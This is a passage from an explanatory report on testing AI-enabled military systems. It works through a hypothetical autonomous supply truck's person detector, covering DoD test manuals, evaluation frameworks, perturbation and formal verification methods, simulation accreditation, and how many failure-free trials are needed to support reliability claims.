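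Analysis works best on the conventional parts of the truck. Engineers could prove mathematically that the radar's hand-written rule always commands the brakes when the radar reports an object within stopping distance. The proof would not cover whether the radar detects a person lying on the road, so the plan would still need the dummy trial.

### Frameworks for organising the plan

The guidebook draws on the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. DoD picks out three of the framework's functions as the main ones for testers:

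- Map: identify hazards, document the developers' choices of training data and model, relate the model's performance measures to the mission, and decide what instruments the tests will need.
- Measure: find out the capabilities, limitations and hazards of the model and the system.
- Manage: rank and reduce the risks. The testers' part is to report their evaluations, so that others can weigh risk against benefit.

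Most of the specific tasks come under "map", before anyone runs a test. The record of developers' choices is a useful addition to the procedure in MIL-STD-882E, which predates modern machine learning. But the guidebook's version of the three functions has no severity categories or risk matrix, so the truck's testers would still need the hazard ratings to decide whether to spend their last week on missed pedestrians or on false stops.

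The test frameworks from DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office cover four areas: the model, its integration with people, its integration with other hardware and software, and operational testing. These resemble the levels in the truck's plan, although the office treats data as part of model testing. For technical integration, the office advises testing the AI component alone, making sure the rest of the system is stable, and then combining them in small steps, so that engineers have fewer possible causes to examine when something breaks.

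The office's advice on people is more detailed, with a recommended action for each of 13 topics. For the truck, testers would check whether supervisors know the detector's limits, measure their workload in normal and abnormal conditions, and assess their training with ordinary soldiers instead of engineers or hand-picked crews. The office found no ready-made measures for two of the topics: explanations of a model's output, and emergent behaviour, which is unexpected behaviour that arises when parts of a system interact. For emergent behaviour, it recommends letting participants act freely in trials and following up on anything odd.

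*Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework* (Lanus, Meno and Freeman, 2025), from Virginia Tech, covers when to repeat tests in more detail. It sorts risks by the phase of development in which they arise, the problem the AI solves, the type of learning algorithm, and the AI's interactions with people, other equipment and its surroundings. Testers then choose methods and measures to reduce each risk. A static system needs one test at the end of development, while a system that developers update periodically needs tests at fixed intervals. Nobody can test every input to a system that keeps learning in service, so testers need a baseline and criteria for when to test again.

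If developers retrain the truck's detector every week and testers examine it every month, three of every four versions may go into service untested. Lanus and colleagues point out that testers miss faults whenever they test a system less often than it is updated. Their example is cognitive electronic warfare, in which equipment senses radio signals and adapts its response, sometimes during operation. They also remind testers to keep established practices, since the truck still needs ordinary tests of its brakes and wiring.

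MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, has proposed a measure based on how developers build a system. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) describes checklists that the lead tester completes with the programme's management and technical experts. They must complete the last assessment before the team writes its test strategy. One checklist has 14 items on detailed requirements, including whether end users helped to write them and whether the requirements define what the system does outside the model's safe limits.

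The tests depend on what the programme has already specified and documented. If the requirements define the hardware's limits, testers test up to those limits. If not, they test the hardware until it fails. If the programme has documented how to replace a model, an AI expert reviews the procedure. Otherwise, the testers request a live demonstration of retraining and redeployment.

Pomales and Charnetzki describe the measure as a quantitative measure of trustworthiness, but the definition they cite concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A truck that protects its information perfectly could still hit someone. A high score would show that the developers had followed recommended practices, which might help testers decide where to look. It should not lower a hazard's rating without evidence about the truck itself.

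None of these frameworks has a documented trial on a real weapons programme. TRAITES was still a recommendation in September 2025, when MITRE's team was looking for partners to run pilots. DoD's summary of its AI office's frameworks does not name a programme that has used them. All of these frameworks are best used as checks on a plan that starts from the hazards. For example, the NIST functions could reveal a missing instrument, and TRAITES could reveal a test with no repeat scheduled.

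### What the operational test manual requires

Operational testers have firmer rules. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department's page on its operational test manuals lists it as one of five that accompany DoD's operational test instruction. The manual appears to still be in force, since the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, includes it with no recorded change. The newest entry on that list dates from 10 July 2026.

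The manual focuses on supervised learning, like that behind the truck's detector. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. Under its rules, an operational test plan must:

- account for conditions that may push the system outside its expected limits, including accidental or malicious corruption of data, and give priority to test cases accordingly;
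- explain how the training and validation data relate to the test data;
- state when, how and how often developers train the models, including any training during the test, and identify the retests required;
- identify how performance is changing and how the changes relate to earlier tests;
- separate real data from synthetic data;
- describe the test facilities and their planned use, with attention to range plans and safety;
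- record the simulations that support the test;
- meet the requirements of DoD's directive on autonomous weapons, where it applies.

The broader test strategy must also include separate plans for evaluating system safety in the AI's critical functions, evaluating people and machines as a team, and monitoring the system after fielding.

The manual requires developers to train a model on one dataset, tune it on a second and check the finished model on a third, which they share with the testers. Operational testers then use an independent dataset that developers never see and that shares no examples with the other three. It must represent realistic operations and include conditions unlike those in training. For the truck, those conditions might include snow, unfamiliar uniforms and a cracked lens.

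An overlap between the training and test data could hide a serious weakness. Suppose testers use 1,000 pictures of people, 400 of which were in the training data. The detector finds everyone in those 400 but misses 60 people in the other 600. The measured miss rate is 6 per cent, although the rate on new pictures is 10 per cent.

The manual requires a strategy for evaluating safety, but it does not list MIL-STD-882E among its references or require a table that traces each hazard to a test. Testers and safety engineers therefore have to link hazards to tests themselves. Otherwise, a programme could prepare all the required documents without testing whether the truck moves after a collision.

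### Access to data, models and instruments

Testers can't carry out much of this plan without the developers' help. Two short documents, the data card and the model card, are a good start. A data card records where the data came from, when and why they were collected, what the labels mean, how developers altered or added to them, and any known limitations. A model card describes the model, its intended use and its known weaknesses. If the truck's data card shows that every picture came from a desert in summer, the testers know to look for failures in forests and snow.

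Developers write the cards, so a card will not include a weakness its developer missed. DoD therefore advises testers to explore the data as well as read the card. They might find that the labellers marked standing people carefully but overlooked many lying in shadow.

To explore the data, the government needs a contract that gives it access. Standard clauses on "data" may not cover training data, and those on "software" may not cover the trained model. The main federal purchasing rules also include a presumption that the government generally will not pay for data. Contractors may regard their synthetic data and details of their models as trade secrets. DoD suggests that programmes could invite bids with different levels of sharing, while testers estimate how much time and money each level would save them.

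Manual 5000.101 makes the programme manager responsible for access to training data and technical specifications. Operational testers should also work with the manager to obtain the trained parameters, the training methods and the contractor's safety documents. They have to do so early, because these rights are likely to cost more once the contractor has won the work. In a 2025 report, GAO recommended that DoD policy require testers to be involved in acquisition strategies. DoD agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

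Testers need the training data to be sure that their own pictures are new to the model and to see which conditions the developers neglected, and they need the software to run a faithful simulation. Without them, testers can still drive the truck towards dummies, but they will need many more trials and will understand less about each result.

Instruments inside the truck are just as important. Suppose the truck stops for a dummy in all 30 trials. If the testers record only the stops, both sensors seem to work. If they also log each sensor's output, they may find that the camera's detector reported the dummy in only 12 trials and that the radar stopped the truck in the other 18. The radar results would be encouraging, but the camera's misses would be alarming because the truck would have to rely on the camera if the radar has trouble detecting people lying down.

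When a trial fails, the same logs help engineers find the cause. DoD lists five common causes: unrepresentative data, a flawed decision algorithm, wrong information reaching the algorithm, poor integration with the rest of the system, and a concept of employment that overburdens users. Each needs a different repair. For example, retraining the detector will not help if a slow connection delays its reports. The logging instruments add weight and use space and power, so testers have to request them while engineers can still change the design.

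### Keeping the test itself safe

Tests are meant to reveal what the truck does wrong, so it may do something dangerous during one. Before service members take part in an operational test, the safety evaluator must issue a document called a Safety Release, based on earlier test results and the assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to the guidebook, the safety evaluator is typically the test manager. The test manager knows the test well but also has a schedule to meet, which is a good reason to involve the military service's safety authorities from the start.

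DoD expects these authorities to look closely at any unexpected behaviour in earlier trials. If the behaviour was harmful or unexplained, the testers must describe in detail how they will prevent it from recurring and how they will detect and stop it if it does. They should also expect to show that ordinary operators, not only the engineers, can recognise bad behaviour and stop it promptly.

The range would need an emergency cut-off for the truck that does not depend on the detector or the normal radio link. If the cut-off applies the brakes three seconds after the link fails, the truck will travel 33 metres before it starts to brake and another 15 metres while braking, or 48 metres in total. Everyone on the range would have to stay well beyond that distance from the truck's possible path, because loose gravel or weak brakes could lengthen the stop. The testers should check the cut-off on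 an empty range before they rely on it.

In March 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that test-range safety rules should reflect the different risks of uncrewed systems. The truck shows why this is reasonable. If an empty truck worth $400,000 rolls into a ditch, the loss is Marginal under MIL-STD-882E, but the same accident could be Catastrophic with a driver in the cab. A rule designed to protect a crew may prevent testers from driving an empty truck until it fails, even though the test could reveal a defect that would later kill someone.

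Test rules for uncrewed trucks need not be looser in every respect than those for crewed ones. If a software fault sends an uncrewed truck towards spectators or off the range, nobody is aboard to take the wheel. A safety driver protects people outside the truck but could be hurt in a rollover. Testers could run the most violent trials with an empty truck inside a large closed area, and use a safety driver for slower trials near other people.

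## Measuring typical and worst-case behaviour

Testers of the supply truck need to know how well its detector usually performs and how badly it can fail. The same trials may not show both, because a learned model can fail under conditions that fall between two sets in which it performs well. The Department of Defense therefore expects testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, possibly with different methods.

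### What a designed experiment can miss

Testers usually measure average performance with a designed experiment. They choose the conditions that matter, such as sun height, dust and speed, vary them together in a planned pattern, and fit a smooth curve or surface to the results. They use the fit to predict performance between the test points, and the scatter of the results to judge how far to trust the prediction. Both steps assume that performance changes smoothly.

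Suppose testers drive the truck towards dummies with the sun 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 degrees above the horizon. At each angle, the detector reports the dummy too late in 1 per cent of encounters. The fitted line predicts 1 per cent everywhere, with little uncertainty. But when the sun is between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees, glare on the lens makes the detector report too late in 60 per cent of encounters. The true average over the 40-degree range is (39 × 1% + 1 × 60%) / 40, or about 2.5 per cent. The experiment underestimates the average by a factor of 2.5 and the worst case by a factor of 60. The sun takes at least four minutes to climb one degree, so a truck heading east could spend several minutes every morning braking too late for most of the people in its path.

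Adding test points helps less when a failure depends on several conditions at once. A failure that occurs only within one-fortieth of the range of each of three conditions occupies one part in 64,000 of the possible combinations. Testers sometimes use a covering array, a set of tests in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. For ten conditions with five settings each, this takes a few dozen tests, compared with nearly ten million for every combination. A covering array can still miss a failure that requires three particular settings together or occurs between two tested settings.

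The way testers summarise errors can also hide the worst case. Suppose a model estimates the distance to a person, and in 100 trials it is wrong by half a metre 99 times and by 20 metres once. The average error is 0.7 metres, which looks harmless. Squaring the errors, averaging them and taking the square root gives 2.1 metres, because squaring gives large errors more weight. Only the maximum reveals the 20-metre error. Such extreme outliers are not unusual in learned models, although the bell-shaped errors often assumed in classical statistics would make them practically impossible. Developers can train a model to limit its largest error, but this usually makes it less accurate on average, so testers should find out which measure the developers chose.

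### Checking the training data

Testers can look for likely failures before they run the model. They check a random sample of labels by hand, plot how often each condition occurs, and look for outliers and duplicates. They should also count combinations of conditions, because a combination can be rare even when each condition seems well represented. Suppose the truck's developers have labelled 12,000 people, of whom 600 (5 per cent) are lying down and 2,400 (20 per cent) appear at dusk. If posture and light were unrelated, about 120 people would be lying down at dusk, but the testers find only four.

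Too many examples of one thing can also cause errors. If giraffes are greatly overrepresented in the training pictures, a model may report giraffes where there are none, a fault known as "giraffing".

Testers also need to check whether synthetic pictures vary in the same ways as real ones. They can use principal components analysis, which finds the main ways in which the items in a collection differ. If real pictures differ mostly in light and background while synthetic ones differ mostly in where people stand, the program that generated the synthetic ones probably left something out. A close match is less informative, because the detector may rely on a fine detail that the analysis ignores, so testers should also compare the detector's errors on real and synthetic pictures during training.

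Checking the training data can reveal a gap, but it can't show how the model will behave in the missing conditions. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) says that a model with no training data from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in such weather. That is a sensible assumption until someone tests the model, although a detector trained in summer might still find people on a clear, cold day.

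Mistakes in the test data are especially misleading. If the labellers missed a man lying in shadow and the detector also misses him, the scoring program counts the result as correct.

### Perturbation and metamorphic tests

In a perturbation test, testers start with pictures that the detector handles correctly. They change each one slightly, for example by adding faint noise or blur, run the detector again and count how often its answer changes. Then they repeat the test with larger changes. Suppose they make 20 noisy copies of each of 1,000 pictures, and for 30 of those pictures the detector misses the person in at least one copy. If most of those 30 pictures show distant figures on pale gravel, the developers know what kind of data to collect.

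Testing with random noise finds only some of the weak spots, because a million-pixel picture can change in far more ways than 20 copies can sample. Deliberately chosen changes can be much more effective at finding them. In a well-known experiment cited by the National Academies, researchers altered stop signs so that a model classified them as speed limit signs.

A good result can mislead too, because the test excludes people the detector never finds. A detector that misses everyone lying down could still appear very stable. The test also measures only the detector, and the truck may still brake in time if the detector loses a person for a single frame.

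Perturbation tests need pictures with known answers, and labelling them takes time. Metamorphic testing can use unlabelled pictures, because testers need to know only how the answer should respond to a change. Some changes should make no difference, so the detector should find the same number of people in a picture and its mirror image. Other changes should have a known effect, such as a shorter estimated distance when a simulated person moves closer.

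Testers write down such a rule, apply the change to many inputs and investigate the pairs of outputs that break the rule. Suppose they mirror 5,000 frames of patrol video, and the system counts a different number of people in 140 of the mirrored frames than in the originals. At least one count in each of those 140 pairs must be wrong, and the testers learn this without labelling any frames.

The method doesn't catch consistent errors, since a detector that misses the same person in both pictures still satisfies the rule. The 140 pairs that broke a rule are therefore evidence of at least 140 errors, but they don't give the detector's error rate. The rules can also be wrong. Darkening a picture slightly should not stop the detector from finding a person, but if the picture gets dark enough, nobody could see them. Someone who knows the mission should check each rule and decide how large a change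 it covers.

### Searching for failures in simulation

A search program uses the results of simulated tests to choose the next ones. Testers first define each encounter by a few numbers, such as sun height, speed, dust and the person's position, and choose a score that shows how close the truck came to an accident. The program runs an initial batch, tests variations of the encounters with the worst scores, and repeats this until it runs out of time.

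The score has to reveal near misses. In the example with the sun, suppose the detector first reports the dummy at 45 metres when the sun is at 15 or 25 degrees, but at 38 metres when it is at 17 degrees. The truck needs only 21 metres to stop, so all three runs pass, and a pass-or-fail score can't distinguish them. If the score is the distance at first report, the program moves from 17 degrees towards 19 and soon reaches the dangerous band. But if performance drops without declining gradually first, the scores can't guide its search, and the program does little better than random testing.

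Even good search programs miss failures. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems with deliberately hidden failures that standard search methods have difficulty finding. Search results also don't give a failure rate. If 200 of 1,000 runs fail, the program may have kept testing near the same failure. To estimate a rate, testers need a separate sample of encounters that represents the truck's normal use.

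Search is particularly useful when the contractor does not let the government run the model on its own, outside the truck. Testers can then search a simulation of the whole truck for the faults that learned models tend to have.

### Explanation methods

A detector can pass a few tests by luck, or for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. Explanation methods estimate which parts of an input most affected the output. A saliency map, for example, shows how much the score would change with a very slight change to each pixel.

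One widely used method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). Testers make many copies of one picture, each with different parts covered, and record the detector's score for each copy. They then fit a simple formula that gives every part of the picture a weight. Suppose the detector's score for "person" is 0.9 on the original picture, 0.7 with the person covered and 0.3 with only the person's shadow covered. The detector seems to rely mostly on the shadow, so it may fail under an overcast sky. The testers can check this by repeating the trial on a cloudy day.

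Developers can also remove an input altogether, retrain the model and measure how much its predictions change. Shapley values extend this comparison to every possible combination of the other inputs. For a chemical detector with 20 sensor readings, an exact calculation would require 2²⁰ models, or more than a million, so analysts have to approximate.

These methods help testers decide what to test next, but a sensible-looking explanation does not prove that the model is reliable. LIME's formula holds only near one picture, and covering a patch of that picture may itself cause detector errors. LIME also works better when the output is a number, such as a score, than when it is a label. Even if the weights fall on the person instead of the shadow, the testers still have to try the detector in other conditions.

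### Proving that a failure cannot occur

Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a system has a stated property. For a neural network, the property often has this form:

F(x) > 0 for every x in B

B is a range of inputs, and F(x) could be the amount by which the detector's score for "person" exceeds its score for "no person". *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how one such program works. The program calculates a lower limit for F that holds everywhere in B. If the limit is above zero, the property is true. Otherwise, the program splits B into smaller ranges and calculates a limit for each, because the limits become more accurate as the ranges shrink. It can process tens of thousands of ranges at once on a graphics processor.

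A very small example shows why splitting helps. Let x be the brightness of one part of a picture, from 0 to 1, and let

F(x) = 0.2 + x − max(0, x − 0.5)

The simplest method takes the worst value of each term separately. The smallest x is 0 and the largest value of the last term is 0.5, so the lower limit is −0.3, which is too low to prove the property. But these two values cannot occur together, because the last term reaches 0.5 only when x is 1. If x is between 0 and 0.5, the last term is zero, so F is at least 0.2. If x is between 0.5 and 1, F is at least 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.2. Together, these cases prove the property for every brightness. Alpha-beta-CROWN uses sloping lines as limits instead of fixed numbers, which usually gives tighter results.

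The guidebook's example of a network that such tools can handle has 10,000 neurons, or basic units of calculation, but that result dates from 2018. The tools in the 2026 competition, which alpha-beta-CROWN won, were given much larger networks. The largest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the tasks ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. Researchers now attempt proofs at this size, but the classifier's inclusion doesn't show that the tools succeed.

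One set of tests on smaller networks measured how many inputs proofs could cover. It used 10,000 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, and networks that developers had trained specifically to make proofs easier. One network classified 83.5 per cent of the photographs correctly. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved that 66.0 per cent would still get the right label if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. It reached the time limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph on another 6.6 per cent. To protect against changes of up to 8 steps, developers had to train a different network, which classified only 57.2 per cent of the photographs correctly, and the proofs covered 35.5 per cent.

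The truck's detector is harder to verify than these classifiers. The competition included a relative of YOLO, a family of models that locate objects in images, but its designers had made the network much smaller and cut the input to 52 by 52 pixels. An ordinary high-definition camera supplies about 770 times as many pixels. In 2025, the Department of Defense regarded formal methods for machine learning as largely a research area, which still seems right for full-sized detectors.

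Proofs are more practical for small networks with few inputs. One long-standing competition problem uses networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs, and engineers can write safety rules for large parts of the input range. If the truck used a small network to set brake pressure from speed, slope and distance, its engineers might be able to prove that the network never set the pressure too low.

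A proof covers only the property it states. For example, a proof that faint noise cannot hide the people in 1,000 test pictures does not show that the detector will find a person in a posture missing from those pictures. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and many learned models use heavily rounded numbers to save time and power. A value of F(x) that is slightly above zero in the proof may therefore be negative when computed on the truck. Engineers can require a margin, such as F(x) > 0.01, but they have to show that it exceeds the rounding error.

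A verification program can itself have faults. Ladner and colleagues describe how the competition uses problems with known answers to catch them. A wrong answer loses 150 points, while a right one earns 10. Two researchers built the second-place program, vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant. AI may make these tools much cheaper to develop, but testers will still need to check them before relying on a proof.

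### Approving data, models and simulations

Test results also feed into VV&A. Under *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024), verification and validation continue throughout the life of a model, simulation or dataset, and accreditation covers only a specific intended use. The instruction does not mention AI. Its definition of a model, "a representation of a system, entity, phenomenon or process", fits a flight simulator better than a person detector, but DoD's guidebook applies the instruction to both.

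| | Training data | Learned model | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Are the labels and formats correct, and is there enough data? Has anyone tampered with it? | Does the model perform its task on data held back from training? | Does the simulation match its developers' description and specifications? |
| Validation | Does the data represent the mission and its surroundings? | Is the model good enough for the mission and its users? | Does the simulation match the real world closely enough for the planned use? |
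| Accreditation | For which missions may developers use it? | For which use has an authority approved it? | For which tests may testers rely on it? |

An approval for one purpose does not extend to others. If an authority accredits the truck's pictures for desert routes, a programme that wants to use them for a forest vehicle needs a new decision. The records must identify the version, the intended use, the acceptance criteria, the limitations and who made the decision. The work should be proportionate to the risk, so a detector that controls a ten-tonne truck should receive more scrutiny than one that sorts holiday photographs.

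The instruction leaves detailed procedures to the military services and other parts of DoD. When the guidebook appeared, there was no official guidance for learned models or training data. DoD expects testers to insist that the data reserved for independent tests be accredited. This is sensible because developers benefit from test data that suits their model.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) adds rules for simulations that replace live trials in operational and live-fire testing. Authorities may accredit a simulation only for the planned evaluation and only for conditions where verification and validation are complete. Testers may not validate the simulation with data that developers used to build or tune it, and they must estimate the uncertainty in its results. If live data are missing, authorities may be unable to accredit the simulation.

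A simulation that meets these rules for ordinary software may still be wrong for a learned model. Suppose engineers simulate the truck's radar and brakes. The hand-written braking rule uses only distance and speed, so the engineers check that simulated and real stopping distances agree to within half a metre, and obtain accreditation. They don't have to check the texture of the gravel in the simulated images because the braking rule doesn't use images, but the camera's learned detector may depend on that texture.

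To validate the simulation for the detector, testers could film a set of live approaches to a dummy, recreate each one in the simulation and run the detector on both. If the detector first reports the dummy at 34 metres in the live film and at 52 metres in the simulation, the simulated pictures are too easy. Testers should include approaches in which the detector fails, since a simulation can reproduce every success without reproducing the failures. Timing also matters, because if the simulation delivers each picture a tenth of a second too early, a simulated truck travelling at 40 km/h has an extra 1.1 metres in which to stop.

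Manual 5000.102 allows testers to use physical laws to extend results to conditions without live data, provided they quantify the uncertainty. This can work for the brakes, since engineers can calculate how stopping distance increases with speed. Engineers have no comparable law for how the detector responds to thicker dust, so testers must either collect live footage in those conditions or leave them out of the accreditation.

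### Why a good model can make a poor system

A model can pass verification easily and still fail validation. One example is the guidebook's chemical detector, which was trained to avoid missing attacks even if that meant more false alarms. The guidebook gives no figures, so the following calculation uses invented ones.

Suppose the detector takes one air sample a minute, or 1,440 a day, and troops expect one attack in 100 days. For simplicity, each attack affects one sample. After every alarm, the troops wear protective suits for 20 minutes. Developers offer two versions of the model and test both in a laboratory on 1,000 contaminated samples and 1,000 clean ones.

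| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated samples detected | 99.9% | 95% |
| Clean samples that cause a false alarm | 1% | 0.01% |
| Laboratory accuracy | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| Share of laboratory alarms that are real | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| False alarms in service | 14.4 a day | About 1 a week |
| Time in suits because of false alarms | 4.8 hours a day | 3 minutes a day |
| Share of alarms in service that are real | 0.07% | 6% |

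Model A detects more attacks and has the higher laboratory accuracy, but in service it would produce about 1,440 false alarms for every real one. Its alarms would be real far less often than in the laboratory, because half of the laboratory samples were contaminated, compared with one in 144,000 in service. Accuracy in service is also a poor guide, because a useless detector that never sounded an alarm would be right 99.999 per cent of the time.

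To choose between the models, someone has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed attack. Model B misses an extra 4.9 per cent of attacks, which at one attack in 100 days comes to 0.00049 a day. Model A causes 14.256 extra false alarms a day, or about 29,000 for each extra attack it detects, so it is better only if a missed attack is worse than that many false alarms. Commanders might reasonably decide that it is, since one attack could kill many people while a false alarm causes 20 minutes of discomfort.

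That comparison assumes that troops respond to every alarm. If 14 false alarms a day lead them to ignore half of all alarms, model A protects them in about 50 per cent of attacks. Model B protects them in 95 per cent if they still respond to all its rare alarms. Laboratory scores don't account for how troops respond, so testers have to measure that as well as what the model detects.

Developers can train several versions of a detector with different penalties for misses and false alarms, and plot each version's detection rate against its false-alarm rate. They often favour the bend in the resulting curve, where further gains in detection start to bring many more false alarms. The Department of Defense warns that this point may not be the best one for the mission. It also advises against relying on standard combined scores such as F1, which gives equal weight to the share of attacks detected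 and the share of alarms that are real. Before the programme writes the specification, testers can show commanders how many missed attacks and hours in protective suits to expect from each version.

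## How many failure-free tests are enough

The supply truck's target is a chance below 1 in 1,000 that a given truck will ever hit someone. To check this, testers need a random sample of encounters with people. They can estimate a failure rate from such a sample even if the detector behaves erratically between test points. The method also works if the detector always gives the same answer to the same picture, because chance decides which pictures it receives. The difficulty is that the sample must include a large number of encounters.

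### The sample-size formula

In each trial, the truck approaches a dummy and either brakes in time or fails. Suppose the probability of failure is p in every trial, and the trials are independent, so that one result gives no information about the next. The probability of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers choose n so that a truck with a failure probability of p or worse would pass all n trials at most 5 per cent of the time:

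(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The top of the fraction is about −3, and for small p the bottom is about −p, so n is roughly 3/p. To show a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, testers need 2,995 trials without a failure. For 1 in a million, they need about three million.

The 95 per cent describes how reliable the test is, not the chance that the truck is safe. A truck with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in each encounter would still pass all 2,995 trials about one time in 20.

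Testers can allow some failures if they run more trials. *MIL-STD-690D*, a US military standard with sampling tables for failure rates, gives the test hours needed to show with 95 per cent confidence that a part's failure rate is no more than one per 100,000 hours. Testers need 299,375 hours with no failures, 474,375 with one or 629,375 with two. They have to choose how many failures to allow before testing, because if they restart the count after every failure, even an unreliable truck will eventually complete 2,995 trials in a row without failing.

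A good truck can also fail the test. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 encounters, a truck that fails once in 2,000 is twice as good as required, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. To have a 95 per cent chance, it would have to fail no more than about once in 58,000 encounters. A programme that can run only the minimum number of trials therefore needs a truck far better than the requirement to be likely to pass.

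### Encounters and lifetimes

Suppose each truck meets people 1,000 times in its life, or once every 200 km. If it fails with probability p in each encounter, and every failure means hitting someone, its lifetime probability of an accident is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

To keep this below 1 in 1,000, p has to be about 1 in a million, and showing that takes three million failure-free trials. If each trial takes five minutes, ten trucks working 2,000 hours a year would need twelve and a half years. If the testers waited for encounters on ordinary roads instead, the trucks would have to drive about 600 million km, six times as far as a fleet of 500 trucks would travel in its service life.

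If a test report gives only "below 1 in 1,000", a reader may make the serious mistake of taking a rate per encounter for a lifetime probability. The table shows how this mistake changes the risk rating for a Catastrophic accident, using the example figures in MIL-STD-882E and one truck's life as the unit.

| Failure-free encounters | Limit per encounter (95% confidence) | Limit for one truck's life | Rating if the reader confuses the units | Rating the trials support |
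|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Remote: Serious | Frequent: High |
| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | Remote: Serious | Probable: High |
| 299,572 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | Remote: Serious | Occasional: High |
| 2,995,731 | 1 in a million | 0.1% | Improbable: Medium | Remote: Serious |

A programme that confused the units would record that it had met its target after 2,995 trials, even though those trials would be consistent with about 500 accidents over the life of a 500-truck fleet.

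The standard's example levels can also cause confusion. The appendix to *System Safety* defines "Probable" as an accident happening several times in the life of an item, but gives it a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. If that probability also covers a whole life, it contradicts the definition. The two roughly agree if the probability is instead per unit of exposure and a life contains about 100 units, each of which would be 2,000 km for the truck.

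A truck with a 63 per cent lifetime chance of an accident is in the Frequent level under the numerical definitions of probability, but closer to Occasional under the verbal ones. If the accident is Catastrophic, the risk is High either way. If it is only Critical, the risk is High under the numerical definitions but Serious under the verbal ones. Programmes should therefore settle their definitions before anyone sees the test results.

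### The case against relying on tests alone

Engineers faced this problem long before they used machine learning in vehicles. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose permitted probability of failure is one in a billion per ten-hour mission. At that rate, its average time to failure would be about ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, to see one fail. If the system processes ten inputs a second, the permitted failure rate is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

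Developers usually fix faults as they find them, so Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined whether testers could extrapolate from the improvement after each fix. In one program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

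Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how much confidence a clean record justifies. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a system except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. By their calculation, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

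The observer should therefore give it only an even chance of running for as long again. By the same reasoning, 3,000 encounters without a failure would give the truck a 75 per cent chance of getting through the next 1,000, which is one truck's lifetime of encounters.

The truck's target is less extreme than the flight software's. At 40 km/h, it is about two accidents per ten million hours of driving, while Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" for rates below one per ten million hours. Testing alone is still an impractical way to show that the truck meets its target, but it can support a more modest claim, since one truck could complete 2,995 trials in about 250 hours.

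Both papers argue that no feasible number of tests could show that software is extremely reliable, though neither claims that such reliability is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini point out that civil aviation guidelines of the time set no numerical limit for software errors because no available method could support one. They object that regulators still demanded very low failure rates and then accepted weaker evidence for them. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a similar tension in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. The standard highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

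### Can other evidence fill the gap?

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, so one reply is to count that knowledge as evidence. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, earlier evidence counts as additional failure-free trials. If the testers can run only 3,000 trials, they need earlier evidence equivalent to nearly three million more. The truck's brakes might have such a record if thousands of other trucks use the same brakes, but a newly trained detector does not.

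The developer's reputation adds much less. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company whose last five detectors all met their targets would have a 6 in 7 chance of meeting the next one's target, or a 14 per cent chance of missing it. Someone would also have to show that the five earlier detectors had met a target of 1 in a million. There is no accepted measure of how similar two software products are, so it is unclear how far the earlier results apply to the new detector.

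Concentrating on severe cases makes better use of each trial. Suppose 1 encounter in 1,000 involves someone lying on the road. If the truck fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those encounters, those failures add less than 1 in a million to the overall failure rate, and 2,995 failure-free trials with dummies on the ground can show this. But that limit uses up the whole permitted rate, and the testers still have no comparable evidence about the other 999 in every 1,000 encounters.

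Engineers testing a bridge can often skip the easier cases, since a bridge that holds 60 tonnes will also hold 30. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this reasoning depends on smooth behaviour and an identifiable source of stress, and software usually lacks both. They regard stress testing of software mainly as a way to find bugs.

Simulation seems to remove the problem of time. If one simulated encounter takes ten seconds, 1,000 computers could run three million in about eight hours. Butler and Finelli accepted that testers can verify very low failure rates if a system rarely receives inputs in use and testers can run them quickly. For example, a system that receives one input a month needs only 16 days of testing if each input takes a tenth of a second. They thought this would seldom help with real-time systems, which process many inputs a second, and warned that checking each answer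 also takes time. The numbers are much more favourable for the truck if a whole encounter counts as one trial.

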